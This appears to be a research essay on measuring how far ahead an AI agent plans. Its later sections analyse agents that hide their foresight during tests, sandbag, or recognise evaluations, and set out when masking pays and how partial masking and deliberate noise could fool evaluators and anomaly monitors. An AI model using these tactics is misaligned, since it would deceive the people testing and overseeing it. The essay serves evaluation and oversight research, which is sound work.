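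An agent that doesn't foresee this change of mind buys the membership and then goes home instead of exercising. One that sticks to its original plan buys it and exercises. One that foresees the change of mind never buys it, so an observer could easily mistake it for a myopic agent, which wouldn't buy it either.

### Several agents with one reward

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) study experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. They assume that the experts' choices differ, since otherwise an observer could not tell the discount factors apart. If two agents with the same reward and the same noise behave differently, at least one of them looks ahead, because two myopic agents would behave identically.

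The difference doesn't show which one. Suppose a busy carver starts on 88% of blocks and finishes 95% of half-carved figures, while an idle carver starts on 12% and finishes 27%. Both sell 98% of finished figures. Either of the following rewards explains all these choices exactly:

| Situation | Money only | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Block | sell 2, carve 0 | sell 2, carve 4 |
| Half-carved | sell 1, carve 0 | sell −4, carve −1 |
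| Finished | sell 4, keep 0 | sell −4, keep −8 |

If the carvers care only about money, the busy one has P = 2 and the idle one has P = 0. The horizons are reversed under the alternative reward, where starting to carve is pleasant but everything that follows is unpleasant. The far-sighted carver therefore sells the block, and the myopic one starts carving.

Observing a third carver with the same reward can help us decide between these two explanations. Suppose it starts on 27% of blocks and finishes 95% of half-carved figures. A carver that wants money and has P = 1 would make exactly these choices, but no horizon produces them under the alternative reward.

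Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern for discount factors. If the observer assumes the wrong factors for the experts, there may be no reward that explains their behaviour, or a false reward may explain it perfectly. With more than two experts, they found that only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit the behaviour. An evaluator would still have to justify assuming that the experts share a reward. Two versions of an AI model, for instance, may differ both in how far ahead they plan and in what training has led them to value.

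### Variables that affect only the future

Economists face the same problem when they model how firms and households make decisions over time. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that any discount factor can explain any record of choices if the researcher places no restrictions on the rewards (explained in Abbring and Daljord, 2018, *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*). Many researchers therefore assume a value such as 0.95.

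Others look for a variable that changes what an agent can expect later but not what it gets now. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) calls the assumption behind this method an exclusion restriction. The broken chisel is such a variable, as long as it doesn't affect how much the carver enjoys the first stage of carving.

Abbring and Daljord describe an American drug insurance plan in which patients paid 25% of the cost of their medicines while their total drug costs for the year were between $275 and $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. Patients at $1,000 and $2,400 pay the same share of today's prescription, but the second is close to losing the discount. A myopic patient cuts back only after passing $2,510, while a far-sighted patient who is near that limit late in the year cuts back before reaching it. The comparison assumes that both patients value today's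 medicine equally, which may be false if the one with the higher total is also more ill.

Even a valid exclusion restriction may leave more than one possible discount factor. The agent's response to the variable equals its discount factor multiplied by the difference the variable makes to the value of its future. The researcher has to infer that difference, and the result depends on the discount factor they assume. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, an agent picks an option 50% of the time in one situation and 49% in another, a difference of 0.04 in log odds. These choices fit a very impatient agent with a discount factor of 0.34 and a future difference of about 0.118, but also a very patient one with a discount factor of 0.95 and a future difference of about 0.042.

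In some tasks, behaviour does settle how far ahead an agent is planning. One is deciding when to replace a bus engine, because replacement resets the mileage and wipes out the effect of earlier choices. Another is a game with a known end, if the rewards for each action are the same in the last two rounds. The last round has no future, so an evaluator can infer the rewards from choices made there, and then infer the discount factor from choices in the second-to-last round. This also works for an AI agent, as long as it doesn't value an action differently just because the game is ending.

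Using several variables that affect only the future also helps test the assumptions. If no single discount factor explains the agent's responses to all of them, at least one assumption is wrong. Identifying the preferences of an agent that gives extra weight to the present takes more than one restriction, because its general discounting and its bias towards the present are both unknown. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) separates the two by using one restriction in each of two periods.

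All these results also depend on what researchers assume about the noise. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Norets and Tang showing that if researchers assume almost nothing about its form, every discount factor fits again, even when they assume a particular formula for the reward. Evaluators can't treat the noise assumption as minor, because language models may not follow the softmax rule.

### Stored policies

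An observer who knows the reward can still mistake a stored policy for planning. For example, a trainer could record what a far-sighted carver does in each situation, then give another agent the resulting list to follow: carve the block, finish the figure, sell it.

Q-learning can produce this kind of agent without a list to copy. The trained agent looks up the stored value of each action and picks the action with the highest value. A myopic agent with the reward r′ makes the same calculation, so the myopic equivalent describes how some real systems choose actions.

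As in the prisoner's dilemma test, telling the agent about a change can reveal that it is following a stored policy, in this case if it keeps starting on new blocks after the chisel breaks. But if the training included broken chisels, the stored policy may already contain the right response. The test is therefore most informative when training is unlikely to have covered the change, which is hard to guarantee for a language model trained on a vast amount of text.

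An agent may also fail to adapt because it misunderstood the news that the chisel is broken. The evaluator can check this by giving it a half-carved figure, so that the broken chisel matters at the next step. If the agent sells that figure but still starts on new blocks, it has understood the news but probably isn't looking two steps ahead. If it carries on carving both the figure and new blocks, the evaluator can't tell whether it is following a stored policy or misunderstood the news.

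Inspecting an agent's internal workings can sometimes settle questions that its behaviour leaves open. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same either way, but her decision procedure would show whether she used the cards or Bob's behaviour. This works only if the observer correctly identifies what each part of the procedure represents, and making that identification is also the main difficulty in looking for plans inside a neural network.

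### Tasks that need little look-ahead

In some tasks, behaviour can't distinguish a short planning horizon from a longer one, because the short one already leads to the best action. Suppose a half-carved figure sells for 3 instead of 1, and the chisel works. A carver with horizon P = 1 compares selling for 3 at the next step with selling for 2 now, and starts carving. A carver with P = 2 compares 4 with 2 and also starts carving. Without noise, every horizon from 1 upwards produces the same choices.

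Noise gives the observer a little information. At β = 1, the carver with P = 1 starts on 73% of blocks and the one with P = 2 starts on 88%. If the true horizon is 2, the observer needs about 45 blocks on average before the evidence favours that horizon by 20 to 1. The observer must know β to make this inference, because a carver with P = 1 and β = 2 would also start on 88% of blocks.

Behaviour cannot always reveal an agent's discount factor either. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues point out that every problem with a finite number of situations and actions has a discount factor above which the best choices stop changing, so those choices cannot be used to distinguish between higher values. In some problems, the best choice never depends on the future. Abbring and Daljord give the example of a firm that can enter or leave a market at no cost. It should do whatever is most profitable in the present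 period, so its choices reveal nothing about how much it cares about later periods.

An evaluator who knows a task's rewards can work out before the test the largest planning depth P that the task can distinguish from smaller ones, by finding the best choices for P = 0, 1, 2 and so on. If those choices last change between P = 2 and P = 3, perfect play shows only that P is at least 3, and more trials of the same task can't distinguish 3 from greater depths.

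### Preferring simple rewards

The myopic carver's reward looks contrived, and in practice it often helps an observer to choose the simplest reward that fits. "Money from sales" and P = 2 explain the carver's behaviour with any set of prices and tools, whereas a table of r′ values needs new entries each time the prices or tools change.

Behaviour is most informative when the researcher decides in advance which few things the agent might value, such as money and fairness in the trust game. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* reports a formal result: if researchers assume a particular formula for the payoffs with a few unknown numbers in it, the data generally determine both those numbers and the discount factor. But the estimate depends on the formula being right. For example, if the formula leaves out the enjoyment of carving, a myopic agent that loves to carve will look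 far-sighted.

Simplicity fails as a general rule for choosing between explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. A program for r′, the myopic agent's reward, can calculate Q from the money reward and the far-sighted planning procedure and return the result, instead of storing values in a table. This takes only a little more code than the far-sighted explanation. They prove that, in any reasonable programming language, explanations that use the greedy or indifferent planners are always nearly as simple as the simplest one available.

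Other versions of the rule don't solve the problem. If the observer penalises only complicated rewards, a reward of zero paired with the indifferent planner gets the lowest penalty. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude that planner either, because running it takes about as long as producing the behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation of a human's behaviour is much more complicated than these artificial ones, because it has to specify so many biases. This may not apply to an AI agent with fewer biases. But even a very simple true explanation of an agent's behaviour would have at most a small advantage over the myopic one.

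A preference for simplicity can also bias the estimated horizon downwards. In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) inferred a reward and a discount factor together from a small number of expert choices to imitate the expert. A discount factor below the expert's own, which means a shorter horizon, often gave better imitation. Longer horizons allow more patterns of behaviour, so they make overfitting easier when there is little data. An evaluator who picked the horizon that best predicted an agent's other choices could therefore underestimate how far ahead it plans.

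### Assumptions to state with an estimate

No estimate of a planning horizon can do without assumptions, but they don't have to include perfect rationality. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, suggest dividing the description of an agent into a part that the analyst fixes and a part that the data determine. For a planning horizon, the evaluator should say which part each of these belongs to:

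- **The reward.** The evaluator may take it from the task's instructions, measure it in choices that have no future consequences, or estimate it along with P. Instructions are weak evidence if the agent might want something else.
- **What each change leaves alone.** If the test changes a later event, the evaluator should explain why the agent's present reward stays the same.
- **How the agent weighs the future.** The evaluator should say whether the model uses a hard cut-off or steady discounting, and whether it assumes that the agent foresees its own changes of mind.
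- **The noise.** The estimate should come with the formula for random choices and the value of β, and the evaluator should report whether other plausible choices change the result.
- **What the agent knows and expects.** This includes its beliefs about any partner, because an unreliable partner can make a far-sighted player look short-sighted.
- **Fresh planning or a stored policy.** If the test can't tell them apart, the estimate describes how far-sighted the behaviour is, not how far ahead the agent looked.
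- **The longest horizon the task can reveal.** Above that limit, the result is only a lower bound.
- **Whether the agent is choosing as it normally would.** All the calculations above assume that it isn't trying to influence the estimate.

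## When the agent may be hiding its foresight

An agent that knows someone is measuring its planning horizon may have a reason to hide it. If it does so by imitating a different horizon, a model fitted to its choices will estimate the imitated horizon instead of the real one.

When an agent may be hiding its foresight, far-sighted behaviour is stronger evidence than short-sighted behaviour. Suppose an agent gives up 1 point now for 3 points four steps later. If the evaluator has ruled out a stored policy and a preference for waiting, the agent must have looked at least four steps ahead. If it takes the 1 point instead, it may be myopic, or it may have seen the 3 points and passed them up to hide its foresight. A myopic agent has no reason to fake foresight deliberately, because the only benefit would be a later gain, which it ignores.

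Suppose an evaluator initially thinks an agent has a 45% chance of being myopic, a 45% chance of planning ahead openly and a 10% chance of planning ahead but masking it. The agent then takes the immediate point in every trial, which practically rules out open planning. The other two possibilities keep their ratio of 45 to 10, so the chance that the agent is masking rises from 10% to 18%. The chance that it is far-sighted falls from 55% to 18%, but more trials of the same kind won't reduce it further, because an agent that masks well makes the same choices as a myopic one. If the agent may know about the test, the estimated horizon is therefore only a lower bound.

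### What masking costs

An agent that masks its foresight gives up reward. Suppose an evaluator offers 1 point now or 12 points eight steps later. An agent that can foresee the 12 points but takes the 1 loses 11 points, or 220 over twenty trials. Masking is worthwhile only if looking short-sighted gains the agent more than 220 points later, for instance through a long period of use with little supervision.

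Let c be the loss per trial, n the number of trials, G the later gain and D the number of steps until it arrives. If the trials follow one another quickly, masking pays when

γ^D · G > n · c, and D ≤ P

Without discounting, the agent in the example needs a gain G of more than 220. With γ = 0.95, it values the 12 points at about 8, so it loses about 7 with each refusal and 139 over twenty. But if the gain arrives 50 steps after the test, each point of it is worth only 0.077 to the agent now, so G has to exceed about 1,800.

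Only agents with D ≤ P have a motive to hide their foresight, and they are the ones an evaluator would most like to find. Suppose the gain arrives 1,000 steps after the test. An agent with P = 50 doesn't count it and takes the 12 points, while an agent with P = 2,000 may refuse them. If the test can separate a horizon of 4 from longer ones, and no nearer gain rewards masking, a measured horizon of 4 means either a real horizon of 4 or a hidden one of at least 1,000.

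A masking agent can give up fewer points by hiding only part of its foresight. In the forty-trial delay test described earlier, a far-sighted agent has to give up 2 points in every trial, or 80 in total, to pass for an agent with P = 0. To pass for one with P = 4, it has to refuse only in the ten trials with the longest delay, giving up 20 points.

The agent also has to copy the noise in a myopic agent's choices. At β = 1, a myopic agent takes the immediate point only 73% of the time, so the chance of it doing so twenty times in a row is about 0.2%. An evaluator who had measured β separately, in choices without later consequences, might notice that the record contained too few mistakes. An agent that anticipated this could add a few deliberate mistakes, each of which would also earn it 12 points.

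### A buyer that misleads a seller

In *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulated a buyer that distorts its choices because a seller is watching. The buyer hides its tastes, not how far ahead it plans, but it has to look ahead to hide them because the seller sets prices after seeing the buyer's first choice.

An apple and an orange lie at opposite ends of a corridor. The buyer walks to one and eats it, gaining the fruit's value minus the distance walked. The seller, who knows the distances but not the buyer's tastes, then sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer buys one. The two fruits' values to the buyer add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices.

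A naive buyer treats the two choices separately, so it has P = 0 in the first choice. A level-0 seller assumes every buyer is naive. A level-1 buyer knows how that seller sets prices and plans accordingly.

Suppose the apple is 1 step away and the orange 9, and the buyer values the orange at 10 and the apple at 0. If the buyer walks to the orange, the seller concludes that the orange is worth at least 9 to it and charges about that much. If the buyer walks to the apple, the seller learns only that the apple is worth at least 1, and prices both fruits at about 5. Leaving out the noise in the buyer's choices, the totals are:

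| First choice | Value minus distance | Later price of the orange | Gain from buying the orange | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Apple | −1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The level-1 buyer gives up 2 points at the start and gains 4 later. To the seller, it looks like a naive buyer with different preferences. The buyer deceives the seller because it maximises reward while predicting what the seller will infer, even though Alon and colleagues gave their buyers no preference for deception.

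When the apple is this close, every level-1 buyer picks it, whichever fruit it prefers. A level-2 seller knows this and ignores the choice. As the apple gets further away, bluffing requires a longer walk, so the level-2 seller takes the choice into account when setting prices, though less than a level-0 seller would. If the buyer walks to the apple when the orange is nearer, the seller treats that as strong evidence that the buyer likes apples. This leaves a level-3 buyer able to deceive the seller only slightly, mostly when the fruits are about equally far away.

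The paper uses mutual information to measure how much an observer learns, on average, about the buyer's tastes from the first choice. In the noise-free example, if all tastes are equally likely, a naive buyer picks the nearby apple 90% of the time, and its choice reveals about 0.47 bits. A level-1 buyer always picks the apple, so its choice reveals nothing.

An evaluator can apply the same reasoning to a horizon test. The more a masking agent would have to sacrifice to make a choice, the more weight that choice deserves. But the level-2 seller reasons correctly only because it knows exactly how deeply the buyer reasons. If the buyer were naive, the seller would discard honest information. Reasoning one level deeper than the agent also quickly comes to require a lot of computation, since the number of planning problems to solve is the number of possible opponent models raised to the power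 k.

### Noticing an opponent that fits no known type

An observer may be unable to reason more deeply than the agent it is watching. A level-k player, for instance, cannot represent an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) proposed a safeguard with which such a player can notice that its opponent fits no type it knows, without understanding what the opponent is doing. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) presented a revised version with an analysis of its false alarms. An IPOMDP is a standard mathematical model of agents that hold beliefs about one another's beliefs, and the ℵ (aleph) marks opponents that those beliefs leave out.

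The main test is a twelve-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender receives 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share, in multiples of 0.1. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way. If it refuses, both get nothing.

The receiver knows of three types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two are myopic and want to keep as much as they can, but they raise their offers after a refusal, up to a limit, so the receiver should refuse their low offers to get higher ones. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept whatever it offers.

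A level-1 sender that plans over the whole game exploits this by opening with a fairly high offer, which a myopic sender would hardly ever make. Under the simulation's softmax rule, a myopic sender becomes about 2.7 times less likely to make an offer with each increase of 0.1, so it is about 55 times less likely to open with 0.5 than with 0.1. The receiver therefore concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them because a random sender is equally likely to produce any sequence of offers. Depending on its limit, the sender kept 40% to 70% more than the receiver expected.

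This is close to masking, because a sender with a full planning horizon looks like one that doesn't plan at all. Like a coaxing trustee in the trust game, it accepts a small loss early on to shape its partner's beliefs.

With the safeguard, the receiver simulates 200 sequences of play for each type it knows and runs two checks after every round:

- The offers must look typical of the type. The program compresses the sequence of offers with gzip, an ordinary file-compression tool, and compares the result with the simulated sequences. A long run of identical low offers compresses too well to be random.
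- The receiver's total reward must fall within the range that the type usually produces.

Two settings, δ for the offers and ω for the reward, control how strict the checks are. At ω = 0.1, the total must lie between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the simulated totals. At ω = 0.3, it must lie between the 30th and 70th. The setting δ works the same way. A type that fails either check is ruled out permanently:

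f(t) = f(t−1) and Z₁(t) and Z₂(t)

Here f(t) is true if the type is still possible after round t, and Z₁ and Z₂ are the results of the two checks. Once no type is possible, the receiver refuses every further offer, so neither player earns anything more.

The deceiver knows all of this and can predict what will set off the alarm. It still posed as a random sender in the simulations, but it had to vary its offers and give away more. The ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. With δ and ω both at 0.3, the deceiver with the lower limit set off the alarm after six rounds.

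A lower ratio doesn't mean the receiver is better off. Without the safeguard, a deceived receiver earns about 0.1 per round. The best settings doubled these earnings against one deceiver. Against the other, the receiver usually earned less than 0.1, because the alarm stopped the game early and both players lost.

### False alarms

The safeguard often wrongly flags an honest random sender as a deceiver. The probability of a false alarm stayed below one half at the loosest settings but rose almost to 1 at strict ones.

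The percentiles explain much of this. At ω = 0.3, the reward check accepts only the middle 40% of totals, so a truly random sender has about a 60% chance of failing it in any given round. At ω = 0.1, the chance is still about 20%. The receiver repeats both checks every round and never reinstates a type that has failed.

Even at the loosest settings, the safeguard reduced the receiver's earnings with an honest random sender from 0.5 per round to about 0.4. With a deceiver, it raised them by about 0.1 at best. On those figures, the safeguard is worthwhile only if deceivers are at least as common as honest random senders. Alon and colleagues describe the mechanism as overly aggressive and suggest replacing its yes-or-no verdict with a graded measure of fit.

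Reasoning more deeply about the opponent can cause false alarms too. In simulations from *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia*, overly cautious agents came to believe that a sincere partner was trying to trick them, and lost rewards as a result. An evaluator who assumes that every short-sighted agent is hiding its foresight would make the same mistake.

### A bluff in a zero-sum game

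Alon and colleagues also tested the safeguard in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. The game uses one of two payoff tables, chosen at random, for twelve rounds. The row player knows which table is in use, and the column player has to infer it from the row player's moves. Both learn their payoffs only at the end. Each table entry is the amount the column player pays the row player.

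| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A naive row player assumes that the column player moves at random. In Table 1, the top row then pays 2 on average and the bottom row only two-thirds, so the naive player chooses top. A level-0 column player sees this, infers Table 1 and picks the middle column, where it pays nothing. (The paper's text swaps the left and middle columns, but the payoffs make the intended play clear.)

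A level-1 row player in Table 1 opens with the bottom row. The column player infers that the game is Table 2, picks the left column to be safe, and loses 4. Over the simulated games, the two players' rewards differed by 7 points on average. A level-2 column player recognises the bluff and picks the right column, gaining 2 whenever the row player chooses bottom. The row player can't represent such an opponent, so it attributes these moves to random error and keeps bluffing.

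With the safeguard, the row player checks how often its opponent makes each move. The share of rounds with a given move, F̂, has to be close to the share F that the known type would produce:

|F̂ − F| ≤ δ · F

If a level-0 opponent would choose a column 90% of the time and δ is 0.2, the observed share must be at least 72%. The level-2 player fails this check, so the row player switches to the row with the better worst case. In Table 1 that is the top row, which has a minimum of 0 instead of −2. An honest row player would choose the same way. The column player's best reply is the middle column, and both players get 0.

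In both games, the deceiver collects its gain during play, so it eventually has to break from its role. But an agent that hides how far ahead it plans in a pre-release test can stay in role throughout the test and collect its gain afterwards. The safeguard therefore works better for monitoring an agent in use than for testing it beforehand.

### The argument that long-term planners can't be tested

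Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* that if humans might at some point withhold reward from an agent trained to maximise it, an agent that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to stop them from being able to. They argue that long-term planning agents in general have the same incentive to deceive people and escape their control. The paper holds that tests are unlikely to reveal this tendency in sufficiently capable agents, so it proposes that governments forbid developers to build such agents and strictly control the resources needed to do so.

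In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen explained why testing fails. An evaluator could find out whether an agent would escape human control by giving it a real opportunity, but the agent might succeed. The evaluator could instead offer a fake opportunity in a sealed environment, but an agent that recognises the fake will also realise that it must pass the test to be released, and will behave well until then.

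The interviewer suggested tricking the agent with a convincing simulation. Cohen replied that this might work for years, with hundreds of papers showing that it works, until an agent appeared that could tell it was in a simulation. The earlier successes would be no evidence about that agent, because they would all come from agents that hadn't recognised the test.

This reply is persuasive about clean results, but testing is still useful because a failure reveals something about the agent. Some capable agents will fail, either because they don't recognise the test or because the later gain isn't worth what they would give up by passing. A developer can't treat a pass as proof of safety, and how much evidence it provides depends on how likely the agent was to recognise the test, which the evaluator would have to estimate separately.

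The proposed ban must also define which systems it covers. Cohen defines a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those that better serve a goal over a long time horizon. A regulator could apply this by examining how developers built and trained a system, so hiding its foresight in a test would not help the agent. But a system can also become far-sighted without being designed to. Krueger and colleagues trained agents to care only about the present round, but some gave up reward in that round to benefit the next. Cohen also accepts that the rule would stop some harmless systems, since nobody knows how to identify them in advance.

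*Position* (2025) proposes basing regulation instead on the sequences of actions that an agent carries out autonomously. An inspector can count these without knowing what the agent is planning. But like METR's time horizon, the count is a poor substitute for P, because a long task may need little look-ahead and a single action can serve a long plan.

Another response is to build agents that have no reason to plan beyond a fixed point in time. Cohen has proposed an agent that works in a sealed room and maximises only the reward it receives in the current episode. A person in the room can talk to it, but the episode ends when that person presses the button to open the door. Nothing the agent does can affect the outside world before the episode ends, so it gains no reward from planning for what happens there.

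Such an agent would have no motive to mask, because any gain from masking would fall outside its horizon. Cohen acknowledges that the design would be inconvenient for work that needs frequent contact with the outside world. Its safety also depends on training that limits the agent's concern to the episode, and given the results of Krueger and colleagues, we can't assume that training will do this.

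### Recognising a test

To hide its foresight only during tests, an agent must be able to tell tests from ordinary use. *AI Testing Should Account for* (2025) warns that a system that understands its own circumstances well might do this and change its behaviour accordingly. The paper compares this with the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode. It adds that a deceptive system might favour misbehaviour that could pass for an honest mistake. In a horizon test, such a system could scatter short-sighted choices so that they look like noise.

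The Volkswagen example also shows that a system can mask its behaviour without looking ahead. The software followed a rule that the engineers had planned. Training could give an AI agent a similar stored policy, for instance by rewarding short-sighted behaviour whenever the situation looks like a test. The calculation above would not apply to such an agent, because the agent never weighs what it loses by masking against a later gain.

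AI developers have reported signs that their own models recognise tests, and some cases in which models scored low on purpose. Neither finding shows that a model hid its planning horizon. A model can recognise a test from its wording without looking ahead, and one that deliberately fails an arithmetic question has hidden its skill at arithmetic.

No well-known published case shows an AI agent hiding its planning horizon specifically. The deceptive agents in the buyer game and the ultimatum game are simulations, and the researchers wrote their rewards and planning procedures. To document a real case, a researcher would need to offer the same agent the same delayed rewards under two conditions and show that it chooses short-sightedly only when it believes someone is measuring its horizon. The researcher would also have to rule out that the wording of the two conditions caused the difference.

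### Making foresight harder to hide

**Higher and varied stakes.** Raising the delayed reward makes an agent give up more points each time it masks its foresight. Suppose an agent doesn't discount and expects to gain 1,000 points later by looking short-sighted. If refusing a delayed reward of 12 points loses it 11 points a trial, it could mask through 90 trials and still come out ahead. If the evaluator raises the delayed reward to 120 points, each refusal loses it 119, and masking becomes a net loss by the ninth trial.

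It also helps to vary the size of the reward. If an agent refuses 12 points and 120 points but accepts 1,200 at the same delay, it can't have a hard planning horizon that ends before the reward arrives. It may have been hiding its foresight when it refused the smaller rewards, or it may discount delayed rewards very steeply.

This countermeasure works only if the agent cares about the rewards. A language model may not care about points offered in a prompt, in which case it loses nothing by refusing them. A very large later gain, such as years of unsupervised operation, could also outweigh anything an evaluator can offer. And an unusually generous offer might make the agent suspect a test.

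When an evaluator changes something the agent will encounter later, the agent has to know about the change, but not that it is part of a test. The evaluator can put the information in an ordinary task, for instance by marking a door as locked on a map the agent already uses.

An agent that is unsure whether it is being tested may still mask its foresight. Suppose it would lose a later gain of 1,000 points if it showed foresight in a test, and it thinks the present choice is a test with probability q. Masking then has an expected benefit of 1,000q points, so if masking gives up 11 points now, the agent will mask whenever q is above 1.1%. To catch such an agent, a hidden test must therefore be convincing enough to keep q below 1.1%.

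They also offer some protection in ordinary use, though. An agent that can't tell tests from ordinary use has to keep masking in both, so it passes up many small delayed rewards. This protection ends when the stakes are high enough. At q = 5%, masking is worth 50 points, so the agent will pass up a delayed reward of 12 but take one of 60. Short-sighted choices at low stakes are therefore weak evidence of what the agent will do at high stakes.

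**Comparing tests with ordinary use.** Measurements on the road exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating, and an evaluator can likewise compare an agent's choices in tests with its choices in ordinary use. If the agent waits for a delayed reward in 16 of 20 ordinary cases but only 4 of 20 matched test cases, chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. Matching cases are hard to find, because ordinary tasks offer different rewards and the agent may have better reason to trust that those rewards will arrive.

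The comparison also comes late, because the agent is already in use. An agent waiting for one rare opportunity would show no difference until the opportunity came. The kind of monitoring Alon and colleagues propose could raise an alarm at the first choice that doesn't fit the horizon found in testing, but an evaluator would need to set the threshold loosely enough to avoid constant false alarms.

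An agent that uses planning to hide its foresight must represent the later gain to decide that hiding is worthwhile. Its choices can look short-sighted while its internal activity still carries information about later steps. Researchers have found and altered such information in networks that play chess and Sokoban, so examining internal activity is the most direct way to check whether an agent that looks short-sighted is planning ahead.

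If an agent looks ahead internally but chooses short-sightedly, it may be masking, or a learned habit may have overridden the look-ahead, as in some of the chess puzzles. To show masking, researchers would have to find that the agent represents both the test and the gain from passing it, and that removing either representation makes its choices more far-sighted. Even if they found no look-ahead, the agent could still be following a stored rule for tests.
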